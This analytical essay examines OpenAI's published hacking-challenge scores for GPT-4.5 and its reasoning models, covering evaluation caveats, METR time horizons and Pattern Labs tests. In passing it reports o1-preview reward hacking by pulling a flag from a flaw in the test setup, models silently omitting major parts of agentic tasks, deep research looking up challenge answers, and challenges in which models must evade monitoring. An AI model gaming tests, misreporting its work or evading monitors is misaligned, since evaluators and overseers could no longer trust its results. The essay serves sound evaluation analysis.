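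A different way of counting attempts can't explain the change either. Taking the best 12 of 16 attempts raises a score by at most a third, which would raise 7.3% to at most 9.7% and leave 0% unchanged. The remaining possible explanations are the prompts, the harness or larger changes to the challenges. A better harness seems the most likely, but this is a guess.

A change of method distorts a comparison only if the models took different versions of the test, and the direction of the distortion matters as much as its size. GPT-4.5 took the test after o1 did, so if OpenAI kept improving the test, GPT-4.5 had the easier version and the true gap is larger than 11 points. The repairs suggest that this is the case. OpenAI warns in its *deep research system card*, published the same month as GPT-4.5, that the scores for o1 and GPT-4o "might have underestimated" those models because they came from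 tests before the repairs.

Changes in the test could explain the gap between GPT-4.5 and o1 only if they made it much harder for GPT-4.5 than it had been for o1. The o3-mini results show no sign of this. OpenAI published o3-mini's 21% on January 31, 2025, four weeks before GPT-4.5's 2%, and both models took the test after the repairs. The comparison with o3-mini is therefore better controlled than the one with o1, though OpenAI may still have changed the test harness in those four weeks.

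### Following instructions

In the December card, o1 scored 46%, 13% and 13% on the three tiers, which is 4, 12 and 3 points below o1-preview, even though o1 is the newer model. OpenAI attributed the difference largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. A model in a harness has to issue commands in the expected format, and one that doesn't can fail a challenge it could otherwise solve.

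The o1 that OpenAI tested also differed slightly from the one it released. According to the web version of the card, OpenAI ran its tests for dangerous abilities on a near-final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from before training was complete). The released versions had the same base model but were better at following formats and instructions, and OpenAI judged that the existing results still applied to them. That judgment may have been reasonable for deciding whether o1 was safe to release, but it doesn't help much with comparing scores. If weak instruction-following really lowered the checkpoint's score on the collegiate tier by 12 points, the released o1 would probably have scored higher than 13%.

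Mowshowitz objected strongly in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had labelled a weaker model's results as o1's. He argued that a safety test should examine the model people will use, and quoted an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon confirming that the tested checkpoint followed instructions less well. Mowshowitz also suspected that OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had not drawn out the model's full ability, citing work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR had given o1 a range of long computer tasks and estimated that about 70% of the model's failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the supplied tools correctly.

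METR's tasks were not OpenAI's hacking challenges, so the 70% figure doesn't apply to them. But the evidence from all these sources suggests that o1's published scores are probably too low. A corrected score would widen o1's lead over GPT-4.5 on the professional tier, though the correction may be small, since o1-preview's advantage on that tier was only three points.

On the collegiate tier, GPT-4.5 scored 16% and o1 scored 13%, which looked like evidence that a large model without reasoning training can do as well as a reasoning model on multi-step attacks. But o1-preview scored 25% and o3-mini scored 21%, so GPT-4.5 may have matched o1 only because OpenAI tested a weak version of o1. None of these differences is very reliable, though. OpenAI mentions in the September card that the professional tier is much larger than the collegiate one. If the collegiate tier has 24 challenges, each is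 worth about four points, and o1-preview's lead over o1 is three challenges, which chance could easily produce.

There is little sign that GPT-4.5 too had trouble with instructions, which would have lowered its scores for reasons unrelated to hacking. Its high-school score shows that it could operate the harness. In a separate OpenAI test, where system and user messages conflicted, GPT-4.5 obeyed the system message 76% of the time, compared with 78% for o1 and 68% for GPT-4o. That test measures which instruction a model prioritizes, so it is only loosely related to the format of commands.

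### Safety training and refusals

The September card gives the best evidence of how much safety training can lower a hacking score. Besides the near-final and final versions of o1-preview, OpenAI tested a pre-mitigation version, which had not had the safety training used at launch. According to OpenAI, the final post-mitigation model roughly matched the pre-mitigation one, so safety training, at least in its final form, seems to have barely lowered o1-preview's score on this test.

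The near-final version had also received safety training, and it scored only 2.5% on the professional tier. OpenAI doesn't explain why the final version did so much better. The earlier one may have refused more often, or the last round of training may have improved it in other ways. If refusals were the whole reason, and GPT-4.5 lost the same proportion of its score to them, its professional score without refusals would be 2% × 7.3/2.5, or about 6%, still less than half of o1's 13%. The same method applied to the high-school scores would raise GPT-4.5's from 53% to 85%, far above o3-mini's 61%. That seems too high, so even 6% is probably an overestimate.

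Refusals can also lower a pass@12 score only to a limited extent. A model that solves a challenge on half of its attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in 12. If it refuses half the time, its success rate falls to 25%, but its chance of at least one success is still 97%. The effect is larger on hard challenges. At a success rate of 5%, refusing half the time lowers the chance from 46% to 26%. But refusing a given share of attempts can never lower the score by a larger share, because each extra success on a challenge adds less than the one before. To drop from o1's 13% to 2%, GPT-4.5 would have to refuse about 85% of the time on the professional challenges it could otherwise solve.

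Refusals on that scale happen in other tests. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, OpenAI reports that GPT-4.5 scored up to 59% on one stage before safety training and 0% on every stage afterwards, because it refused to answer. GPT-4.5 clearly did not refuse the hacking challenges to the same extent, or it would have scored near zero on the easier tiers as well.

On other practical tasks, GPT-4.5 did better after safety training. Its score rose from 35% to 38% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 25% to 40% on a set of tasks such as setting up a server in a Linux environment. The versions before and after safety training may differ in more than their willingness to refuse, and OpenAI's written results for the hacking challenges cover only the version after safety training. Refusals could still account for a point or two of GPT-4.5's deficit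 on the professional-level challenges, but probably not for most of it.

### The limit on rounds

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's limit on rounds of tool use. A limit below the o-series models' 60 would have hurt GPT-4.5 most on the professional tier if the long challenges are concentrated there. A higher limit would have helped it. OpenAI describes the setup in almost the same words in the GPT-4.5 and deep research cards, so it probably used the same unknown limit for both.

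The early results suggest that extra rounds don't help much by themselves. GPT-4o scored 1% on the professional tier in the *GPT-4o System Card*. The near-final o1-preview had twice as many rounds, two more attempts and reasoning training, but scored only 2.5%. This is weak evidence because the challenges had also changed, but it makes it hard to see how a difference in rounds could add 11 points to GPT-4.5's score.

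An identical limit on rounds does not give the two kinds of model the same opportunity. GPT-4.5 was not trained to reason at length between commands, so it may have to use a round to find out what a reasoning model works out in advance, and it would therefore try fewer ideas within the limit. The test does not have to correct for this, because it is part of what reasoning training provides, but GPT-4.5 might gain more than o1 from a generous limit.

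### Unforeseen shortcuts

In September, both o1-preview and o1-mini solved some professional challenges and no collegiate ones, which is strange if the tiers measure difficulty. OpenAI notes that the professional tier is larger and more varied. A larger tier doesn't raise the expected percentage solved, but it does make it more likely that a weak model will solve something. OpenAI adds that most of the solutions the two models found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. One challenge, for example, was meant to require an advanced Python technique, but a model solved it with a simple one. OpenAI also found a case of reward hacking, in which o1-preview obtained a flag through a fault in the test setup instead of solving the challenge as designed. It saw no such behaviour on these tasks when it tested o1.

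Shortcuts make a professional score weaker evidence of professional skill, although they are a legitimate way to solve a challenge and real attackers use them routinely. The in-house expert presumably sorted challenges by the skill their intended solutions require, and a model that finds an easier solution has not demonstrated that skill. o1-preview's 7.3% would be three or four challenges in a tier of 47, so perhaps only one or two of them required anything like professional knowledge.

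This may also explain why o1 and o3-mini each scored the same on the professional tier as on the collegiate tier. If many of their solutions were shortcuts too, a challenge's intended difficulty would have less effect on their scores. OpenAI doesn't describe how the later models found their flags, so readers can't check this.

Shortcuts fit the reasoning explanation quite well. Finding one means trying something other than the expected method, and OpenAI observed that o1-preview and o1-mini were better than GPT-4o at revising a failed plan. GPT-4.5 may have known the textbook techniques at least as well but been worse at looking for a way around them. In that case, the gap on the professional challenges is real, but it measures flexibility on puzzles with unintended weaknesses, which is narrower than offensive cyber skill in general.

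### Memorised solutions

When OpenAI gave its deep research agent access to the web, the agent often found published write-ups of the challenges it was attempting. Those pages could also have been in OpenAI's pretraining data. OpenAI says in the deep research card that excluding test questions and answers from a model's training data is an important step, but removing every copy and discussion of more than a hundred public puzzles is difficult.

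Memorised solutions would probably help GPT-4.5 most, so they can't explain its low professional score. They might explain some of its success on the easier tiers, because more people solve easy challenges and write about them. A model that relied partly on memorised write-ups would do well on the high-school tier and badly on the professional one, as GPT-4.5 does. Its seven-point lead over o1 on the high-school tier could be due to memory as easily as to skill.

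The shortcuts are mild evidence that the early o-series models weren't relying on memorised solutions. In the Python example, OpenAI notes that public solution guides show only the advanced technique, so the model can't have taken the simple one from them.

Reasoning training could introduce a different bias. It needs tasks with answers that a computer can check, and hacking challenges are ideal for that. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* omits the collegiate score of a model called cybermax because OpenAI had trained it on the collegiate challenges. The cards for o1 and o3-mini contain no comparable disclosure. But if OpenAI had included similar exercises in those models' reasoning training, some of their advantage over GPT-4.5 would come from practice at this kind of puzzle. Testing all the models on challenges written after their training ended would rule out memorised solutions,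 but not the benefit of practice.

### What survives

The table below subtracts each reasoning model's score from GPT-4.5's. A positive number means that GPT-4.5 did better.

| GPT-4.5 compared with | High-school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, final (September 2024) | +10 | +16 | −5 |
| o1-preview (December 2024) | +3 | −9 | −14 |
| o1 (December 2024) | +7 | +3 | −11 |
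| o3-mini (January 2025) | −8 | −5 | −19 |

GPT-4.5 trails on the professional tier in every row. Unrepaired challenges, an o1 checkpoint that followed instructions badly, and memorised solutions all bias the comparison with o1 in GPT-4.5's favour, so correcting for them would make its deficit larger. Refusals and an undisclosed limit on rounds could bias it against GPT-4.5, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. There is strong evidence that GPT-4.5 was worse than o3-mini at these professional challenges, and it was probably worse than o1 too.

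The exact size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on which o1-preview result we use. GPT-4.5 trails by 5 points or 14, and by almost nothing against the near-final version. A multiple such as "o1 is six times as good" is even less reliable, because the score in the denominator may depend on a single challenge.

The collegiate comparison is the least reliable. GPT-4.5 leads o1-preview by 16 points in one row and trails it by 9 in the next, entirely because of how OpenAI tested o1-preview. This also casts doubt on GPT-4.5's apparent 16-point gain over GPT-4o on that tier. GPT-4o scored 0% on an early version of the test, and so did o1-preview, which then scored 25% on a later one. GPT-4o's zero may reflect the early test as much as the model's ability, so the collegiate scores are poor evidence that pretraining scale improves hacking.

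GPT-4o's 1% on the professional challenges may also be too low a baseline, because o1-preview's score on them slightly more than doubled between the two reports. If GPT-4o's score had also doubled, it would have equalled GPT-4.5's 2%, and the larger model would have gained nothing on that tier. The apparent effect of reasoning training, measured from GPT-4o's 1%, is 12 points with o1's December score but only about 6 with the final o1-preview's September score, which is closer in time to GPT-4o's test.

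## The rise in scores with deep research, o3 and o4-mini

Two days before GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI published far higher hacking scores for its deep research agent, which runs on an early version of o3 (the successor to o1) optimised for browsing. OpenAI released the finished o3 on April 16, 2025, together with a smaller reasoning model called o4-mini. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives both models' scores. All the scores below are pass@12.

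| Model | Web access | High-school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deep research | no | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| deep research | yes | 92% | 91% | 70% |
| o4-mini | no | 80% | 55% | 41% |
| o3 | no | 89% | 68% | 59% |

Deep research without web access is a better comparison for GPT-4.5 than o1 is, because OpenAI reported the two within days of each other and seems to have used the same setup. Deep research solved 47% of the professional challenges, while GPT-4.5 solved 2%. If that tier had 47 challenges, those rates would mean 22 solved against 1, a gap that chance no longer plausibly explains. GPT-4.5 had kept up with o1 on the two easier tiers, but it trails deep research on them by 29 and 39 percentage points.

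Deep research was the first model that OpenAI rated Medium on cybersecurity. It met the Medium threshold even without web access, but did not reach High when it could browse. OpenAI also warned against reading too much into the scores. Someone attempting a CTF challenge has a single well-defined task, knows that a weakness exists, and gets a hint about how to approach it. A real intruder has to chain several weaknesses together over a long operation while avoiding the defenders.

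### Looking up the answer

Deep research's 70% score with web access is a poor measure of its hacking skill. OpenAI found many attempts in which the agent had read crucial steps, or the flag itself, in a write-up of the same challenge. Other cases are harder to judge. The agent might come across part of a solution or a challenge's source code without searching for it, or it might search for a solution and find only a write-up of a different challenge. OpenAI thinks the second case should not count as contamination.

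To measure the effect, OpenAI threw out the attempts in which the agent found hints or flags. This left some challenges with fewer than 12 valid attempts, so OpenAI compared success rates on a single attempt instead.

| Deep research with web access, pass@1 | High-school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 62.9% | 56.8% | 29.6% |
| Without contaminated attempts | 59.1% | 39% | 17.7% |

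The lower figures are within the margin of error of the results without web access, so browsing seems to have helped mainly by supplying the answers. The correction cuts the success rate by 40% on professional challenges but only 6% on high-school ones, probably because the agent could solve most of those easy challenges anyway. The filter is imperfect because, if the agent mostly searched for help when it was stuck, discarding those attempts leaves too many that were going well. The run without web access didn't have this problem and gave about the same result.

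The agent's successes were spread unevenly across the professional challenges. If its single-attempt success rate of 17.7% had applied to every challenge, it would have solved about 90% of them at least once in 12 tries. It actually solved 47% without the web, so it must have solved some challenges quite often and others almost never.

For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI published only the hacking results without browsing, to stop the models from looking up answers.

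### Thinking longer and practising with tools

OpenAI attributed the lead of o3 and o4-mini over its earlier reasoning models to better tool use and a greater ability to benefit from long rollouts. Tool use here means issuing correct commands to the test machine and interpreting the output. Benefiting from a long rollout means still making progress after dozens of commands. Both abilities are different from thinking for a long time before answering.

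According to OpenAI's *introducing o3 and o4 mini*, the company increased both the compute for reinforcement learning and the amount of thinking at test time by another order of magnitude while developing o3. It also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and o4-mini how and when to use tools. In R&D World, Buntz (2025) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the company trained the models to use tools inside their chain of thought, and that o3 had once made 600 tool calls in a row. OpenAI had allowed o3-mini only 60 rounds in each hacking attempt. OpenAI also trained deep research with reinforcement learning, on tasks that involved searching, clicking through pages and running Python code.

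"Reasoning training" therefore covers at least two things, learning to think for longer and practice using tools to act. GPT-4.5 wasn't trained to think for longer, and OpenAI describes no comparable tool practice for it. The system cards include no model with only one of these kinds of training, so the scores can't show which matters more for hacking.

There is some evidence that tool use matters separately. Alongside the CTF challenges, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on a cyber range, a small simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. One scenario simulated an online shop, where the model had to find an administrator's password on an unprotected server, take over the web server and steal data from cloud storage. No model succeeded unaided or when given a rough plan. OpenAI then supplied part of the attack code, which removes much of the need for insight. With that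 help, o3 and o4-mini usually succeeded, but GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini still struggled and did not always read the code properly. According to OpenAI, the newer models were better at staying focused on the objective and running complicated commands correctly through a remote connection.

Two of the models that struggled, o1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, so reasoning training alone was not enough. OpenAI suspected that o3-mini did badly on a programming test because it followed instructions poorly and mixed up the format for calling tools. If the same happened on the hacking challenges, o3-mini's 21% on the professional tier understates its hacking ability.

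Scores rose by 20 to 46 points from o1 and o3-mini to the April models, which is more than the gap of 11 to 19 points between GPT-4.5 and the earlier pair. All the models in that later rise already had reasoning training. More thinking could explain the rise, but so could better practice with tools, a different base model or a higher limit on rounds (OpenAI doesn't give the limit for o3). The most useful experiment would be to train GPT-4.5 to use tools without teaching it to write a long chain of thought. If its professional score then rose to, say, 30%, it would be misleading to credit the gap to reasoning.

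### Small errors over a long task

A toy calculation shows why models that perform similarly on short tasks can perform differently on long ones. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The model then succeeds with probability pⁿ. The values of p below are invented.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 40 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
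|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 13% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 67% | about 69 steps |

The last column is n = ln(0.5)/ln(p), the solution to pⁿ = 0.5. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in single-step accuracy can lead to large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

They also tested models on a long but very simple task. A model receives a list of words with a number for each, and on every turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning. They used two families of open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without thinking first. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more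 turns. Pretraining scale may therefore help with long hacking attempts by making a model more reliable, as well as by giving it more knowledge.

### Recovering from mistakes

In the toy calculation every mistake is fatal, which is rarely true in hacking. A mistyped command produces an error message, and the model can try again. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 5% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five of its mistakes. Only 1% of steps end in a fatal mistake, and the chance of finishing 40 steps rises from 13% to 67%. Training a model to notice its errors could therefore greatly raise its chance of finishing without making it any better at the individual steps.

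*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) has some evidence that models improved in this way. The researchers read a sample of failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by a newer model, and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had already failed.

Mistakes also make further mistakes more likely, which breaks the assumption that steps are independent. Sinha and colleagues showed this by inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model's history contained, the less accurate it was on turn 100. Even non-reasoning models with more than 200 billion parameters got worse, though they were almost perfect when their history was clean. Qwen3 models, which were trained to think using reinforcement learning, held steady with thinking turned on, even when every earlier answer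 was wrong.

This could explain a good deal about GPT-4.5, because a hard hacking challenge soon fills a model's context with failed commands. A very large non-reasoning model might start well and then get worse as its failures accumulated. But adding numbers is very different from hacking, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Training may not be the only remedy. The effect weakened when they removed earlier turns from a non-thinking model's context, so a harness that trimmed GPT-4.5's history might have raised its score.

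Even after allowing for recovery, the toy model has a deeper problem: it assumes that a longer run can only lower the chance of success. In a hacking challenge, it is often unclear which steps are needed, and extra commands give the AI more chances to find out. Suppose each idea has a 10% chance of working and takes ten commands to try. With 60 commands, an AI can try six different ideas and has a 47% chance of success. With 200 commands, it can try twenty and has an 88% chance. If it keeps trying the same idea, its chance stays at 10% however long it runs. Trying different ideas is closer to what OpenAI seems to mean by making use of long rollouts.

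The toy model also fits the scores badly. With 12 attempts, a model that is 95% reliable at each step would complete a 40-step challenge at least once 81% of the time. That figure would fall to GPT-4.5's 2% if the challenges had about 125 steps, but a model that is 99% reliable would then score 98%. Real models score in between, partly because challenges differ so much in difficulty.

Those differences have also complicated a debate about whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. He took this as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He changed his mind in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*,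 accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which every model's risk of failing at the next moment, if it had not already failed, fell as a task went on.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as agents settling into a task. Suppose a model fails 1% of steps on half of its tasks and 10% on the other half. Its average risk of failure on the first step is 5.5%. By step 41, nearly all the surviving attempts are on easy tasks and the average risk is 1.2%, although the model hasn't improved. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that METR's curves can't distinguish these explanations, and uses repeated attempts at the same tasks to try to separate them. In an older release of METR's data, the results for five leading models are evidence against a falling or constant risk, but only under assumptions that the data can't verify. In a newer release, the answer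 depends on how METR obtained the human times. These curves are therefore not a sound basis for a claim about recovery.

### A large and a small reasoning model

OpenAI describes o4-mini as a smaller model but gives no sizes, so comparing it with o3 is a rough test of what size adds once a model has reasoning training. As one would expect, o3 showed more knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it answered 49% correctly and o4-mini answered 20%.

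On the hacking challenges, o3 leads o4-mini by 9 points on the high-school tier, 13 on the collegiate tier and 18 on the professional tier. GPT-4.5 scored only one point above GPT-4o on the professional challenges, so if size explains o3's lead, it seems to help reasoning models much more. That would favour the view that the effects of pretraining scale and reasoning training multiply. But o3 and o4-mini may also differ in how much reasoning training they had, and the 18-point gap is fairly uncertain. In a tier of 47 challenges, it would amount to eight or nine challenges. If o3 solved everything that o4-mini did and nine more, a gap that large would arise between equally good models only 0.4% of the time. If o3 alone solved 14 and o4-mini alone solved 5, the figure would be 6%.

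An outside test doesn't show the same lead. Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, tested both models before release, and OpenAI summarised the results.

| Pattern Labs' test | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, average success rate | 51% | 51% |
| Network attack simulation, average success rate | 29% | 25% |
| Vulnerability discovery and exploitation, average success rate | 29% | 34% |
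| Easy challenges solved | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Medium challenges solved | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Hard challenges solved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

o3 and o4-mini each solved 23 of the 36 challenges, which were of three types. In evasion challenges, the model has to complete a task without setting off monitoring software. In network attack simulations, it has to explore and plan across several connected machines. In the third type, it has to find and exploit a weakness in software. o4-mini did better than o3 on the type that most resembles OpenAI's CTF test.

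Irregular explains that on its platform a model gets a goal, details of the environment and instructions for its tools, and then has a limited number of interactions. An attempt succeeds if the flag, usually a random string, appears in a command, in the output of a command or in the model's own text. The company writes most of its challenges itself so that models can't have seen the solutions in training. The two tests may disagree partly because a larger model probably remembers more published write-ups, which would help o3 on OpenAI's public challenges but not on unpublished ones. There is no direct evidence for this, though, and the tests also differ in scoring. OpenAI's test counts a challenge as solved after very few successes, while an average success rate reflects how consistently a model succeeds.

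Pattern Labs' test is also too small to settle much. One model solved two more easy challenges, and the other solved two more medium ones. OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number of challenges of each type or the number of attempts at each. The difficulty levels also depend on judgement. Under the scoring system described in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, an expert rates how hard it is to understand the code, find the weakness and exploit it. On 16 challenges from a real contest, these scores predicted fairly well how many teams had solved each one. But Irregular warns that experts may give different scores, and that what is hard for a person may not be hard for a model. The published version of the system doesn't cover network simulations.

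The larger model, o3, doesn't consistently score higher on OpenAI's other tests either. On PaperBench, which asks models to reproduce AI research papers, o4-mini scored 24% and o3 scored 18%. On a test of reproducing code changes by OpenAI's engineers, o3 scored 44% and o4-mini scored 39%. METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability, and o4-mini tasks of about an hour and a quarter.

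Neither model solved any of Pattern Labs' hard challenges, more because of poor judgement than missing knowledge. Irregular writes that the models sometimes planned well, for example by compiling the target's source code to make a copy they could practise on. At other times they found information they needed to progress and then ignored it. OpenAI's summary adds that they could mistake a minor setback for a serious failure and change their whole strategy. GPT-4o had the opposite problem of sticking with a strategy after it failed.

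## GPT-4.5 on knowledge, software and long agent tasks

OpenAI's other pre-release tests of GPT-4.5 mostly don't fit the division that the hacking results suggest, in which pretraining scale adds knowledge and reasoning training adds the ability to work through many steps. If that division held, GPT-4.5 would beat o1 on knowledge tests and lose to it on long tasks. GPT-4.5 clearly beats o1 on one knowledge test but trails it on several others. On most of the software tests, including the longest, it roughly matches o1 and loses badly only to deep research.

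### Recalling facts and applying them

GPT-4.5's clearest win is on PersonQA, which asks questions about people that can be answered from public facts. OpenAI reports 78% accuracy for GPT-4.5 and 55% for o1. The gain over GPT-4o is less certain. The same table gives GPT-4o 28%, a difference of 50 points, but the o1 card, published less than three months earlier, gave GPT-4o 50% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 28%. The 52% hallucination rate listed for GPT-4o in the GPT-4.5 card is also GPT-4o-mini's figure in the o1 card. OpenAI describes the later numbers as results for the newest version of GPT-4o, but someone may have copied the wrong column, in which case the gain is 28 points.

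GPT-4.5's lead over o1 may also come partly from answering more questions. Accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 97% for GPT-4.5 and 75% for o1. If both rates are shares of all the questions, o1 left about a quarter of them unanswered and was right on 73% of those it answered, compared with 80% for GPT-4.5.

Reasoning training doesn't seem to add much of this kind of knowledge. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports 38% for GPT-4o and 47% for o1, but 9% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for o1-mini. The two small models score low with or without reasoning training. This is good evidence for the first half of the division, at least for plain recall.

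The results differ on other tests of knowledge. In the table below, GPT-4o's scores in the last three rows are estimates, made by subtracting the gains OpenAI reports for later models.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | 50% (or 28%) | 78% | 55% |
| MMLU, English | 88.7% | 89.6% | 92.3% |
| MMLU, Yoruba | 62.1% | 68.2% | 75.4% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 41% | 56% | 59% |
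| BioLP-Bench | about 20% | 29% | 33–34% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | about 16% | 18% | 24% |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and OpenAI had it professionally translated into 14 languages. GPT-4.5 scores lower than o1 in English and in all 14 translations. In Yoruba, GPT-4.5 gained 6 points over GPT-4o, while o1 gained 13. This is surprising, because a model trained on more text should have an advantage in a language with relatively little text online.

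The virology test has 350 multiple-choice questions about laboratory experiments that went wrong, some of which require interpreting images. GPT-4.5 scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o and well above the human average of 40%, but o1 gained 18 points over GPT-4o. BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA ask for written answers about faults in laboratory procedures, and o1 leads on both. On WMDP Biology, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, GPT-4.5 scored 85% and o1 and o3-mini each scored 86%, so the test hardly distinguishes the models.

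Most of these questions require a model to apply what it knows, by ruling out options or working out which step in a procedure would cause a given failure. Long deliberation helps with that even if it adds no new facts. In a hacking challenge, too, it helps to know that a certain kind of program is vulnerable, but the attacker still has to work out how the weakness applies to the program in question. GPT-4.5's lead on PersonQA therefore gives little reason to expect a lead in hacking.

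### Software and machine learning

Deep research scores far higher than GPT-4.5 on several practical tests but matches it on two others. The scores below are from the GPT-4.5 card or calculated from the differences it reports.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | Deep research | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview coding problems | 79% | 79% | 0 |
| SWE-Lancer, choosing a proposal | 44% | 51% | 7 |
| SWE-Lancer, writing the code | 20% | 46% | 26 |
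| SWE-bench Verified | 38% | 68% | 30 |
| Agentic tasks | 40% | 78% | 38 |
| MLE-bench | 11% | 11% | 0 |

The interview problems are 18 self-contained exercises of the kind OpenAI gives to job applicants. SWE-Lancer uses real freelance software jobs, each with the price the client paid. In one part the model writes the code, and in the other it picks the best of several proposals. GPT-4.5 "earned" $186,125 of a possible $500,800, slightly more than o1. Deep research's lead over GPT-4.5 is much larger on writing code than on choosing a proposal. We would expect this if GPT-4.5 has good judgement but struggles to carry out long pieces of work. But part of the difference may arise because even a random guess is sometimes right when choosing from a list.

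On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reports that GPT-4.5 scores only 2 to 7 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 also scores 3 points below the 40.9% reported in the o1 card, but chance could easily produce that difference on about 500 problems. OpenAI may also have tested the two models differently. Because o1 couldn't run code or edit files, OpenAI used the open-source scaffold Agentless, had o1 write five candidate fixes for each problem, and averaged the results over the valid ones. OpenAI doesn't name the scaffold it used for GPT-4.5.

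The agentic tasks show the largest gap. They include setting up a server that runs another language model and building a web service that checks users' identities through the Bitcoin network. OpenAI also scores simpler parts of these tasks separately. The automatic grading is not entirely reliable. OpenAI inspected the runs in which o1 and its predecessors had passed some of the main tasks and found that the models had silently left out major parts. In several runs, for example, the model had installed an easier language model than the task required. OpenAI doesn't report a similar inspection for GPT-4.5.

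GPT-4.5, o1, o3-mini and deep research all scored 11% on MLE-bench, the longest test in the card. An agent gets 24 hours to build a machine-learning system for a past competition on the website Kaggle, and succeeds if the result would have won at least a bronze medal. Given the division between knowledge and multi-step work, we would expect a large gap between the models on this test. Each model's score amounts to about eight medals in 75 competitions, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 20%, so the test could miss a moderate difference between them. A gap like the one on the agentic tasks would probably have been visible.

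The scaffold may explain part of this result. OpenAI ran all the models except deep research in AIDE, an agent built for machine-learning problems. AIDE keeps track of earlier solutions and prompts the model to draft a new one or improve an existing one. A model in AIDE doesn't have to manage a long task by itself, so a lack of practice at this would matter less.

o1 and deep research both had reasoning training, but only deep research pulls far ahead of GPT-4.5 on software. Its practice with tools, or its newer underlying model, therefore probably accounts for much of the large gaps. On this reading, o1's lead over GPT-4.5 on professional hacking challenges is unusual, because the two models score about the same on most other practical work.

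### METR's time horizon for GPT-4.5

METR's tests measure long tasks more directly. They cover mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR pays skilled people to do the same tasks so that it can express difficulty as human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimates it by fitting this curve to the model's results:

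P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals 50% at zero, so a model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h.

According to OpenAI, METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days and estimated its time horizon at about 30 minutes. METR ran only quick experiments, in a scaffold optimised for o1. The results seemed consistent with the benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, which placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1. On METR's original set of tasks, METR (2026) estimates time horizons of about 9 minutes for GPT-4o and about 94 minutes for o3.

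If these figures are comparable, GPT-4.5's horizon was about three times GPT-4o's. METR found that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than its ordinary time horizon. A factor of five gives β ≈ 0.86 (with natural logarithms). A model with a 30-minute horizon then has a 23% chance of completing a two-hour task, compared with 10% for a model with a 9-minute horizon. This is a substantial gain for a model without reasoning training, and it counts against the idea that scale adds only knowledge. But the estimate is rough, because METR's 95% interval for GPT-4o runs from 4 to 18 minutes and OpenAI gives no interval for GPT-4.5.

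METR also seems never to have replaced the 30-minute figure with a firmer one. GPT-4.5 doesn't appear in the update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which records additions from March 2025 onwards, or in the table of old and revised estimates that METR published in January 2026. METR's policy is to publish an estimate once a model is public and it has a figure it is confident in, but it also skips models when it lacks the capacity to test them. The omission is therefore weak evidence about whether the early figure was too high or too low.

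### Harnesses built for another model

METR tested GPT-4.5 with a scaffold optimised for o1, and OpenAI ran its agentic tasks with a simple harness written for o1, which finds Python commands in the model's answer and runs them. Both tests would understate GPT-4.5's ability if it tended to lay out its commands differently from o1 or needed more frequent reminders of the task.

METR's guidance recommends more work on this than evaluators can do in seven days. METR (2024) advises evaluators who have several versions of a scaffold to use the one that performs best. METR now describes a process of trying a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choosing a scaffold and fixing spurious failures before the main test, which typically takes at least one to two weeks.

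But o1 also did badly in harnesses that didn't suit it. In METR's simplest scaffold, it seemed to do worse than an existing public model. OpenAI reports that after METR adapted the scaffold slightly, o1 overtook Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on METR's tasks. It also performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. One of the changes had o1 choose among six options at every step, so the improvement came partly from more test-time compute. Even after these changes, METR estimated that about 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious. OpenAI had not told METR which tool-calling format it had used in training, information that would have helped METR find out what was going wrong.

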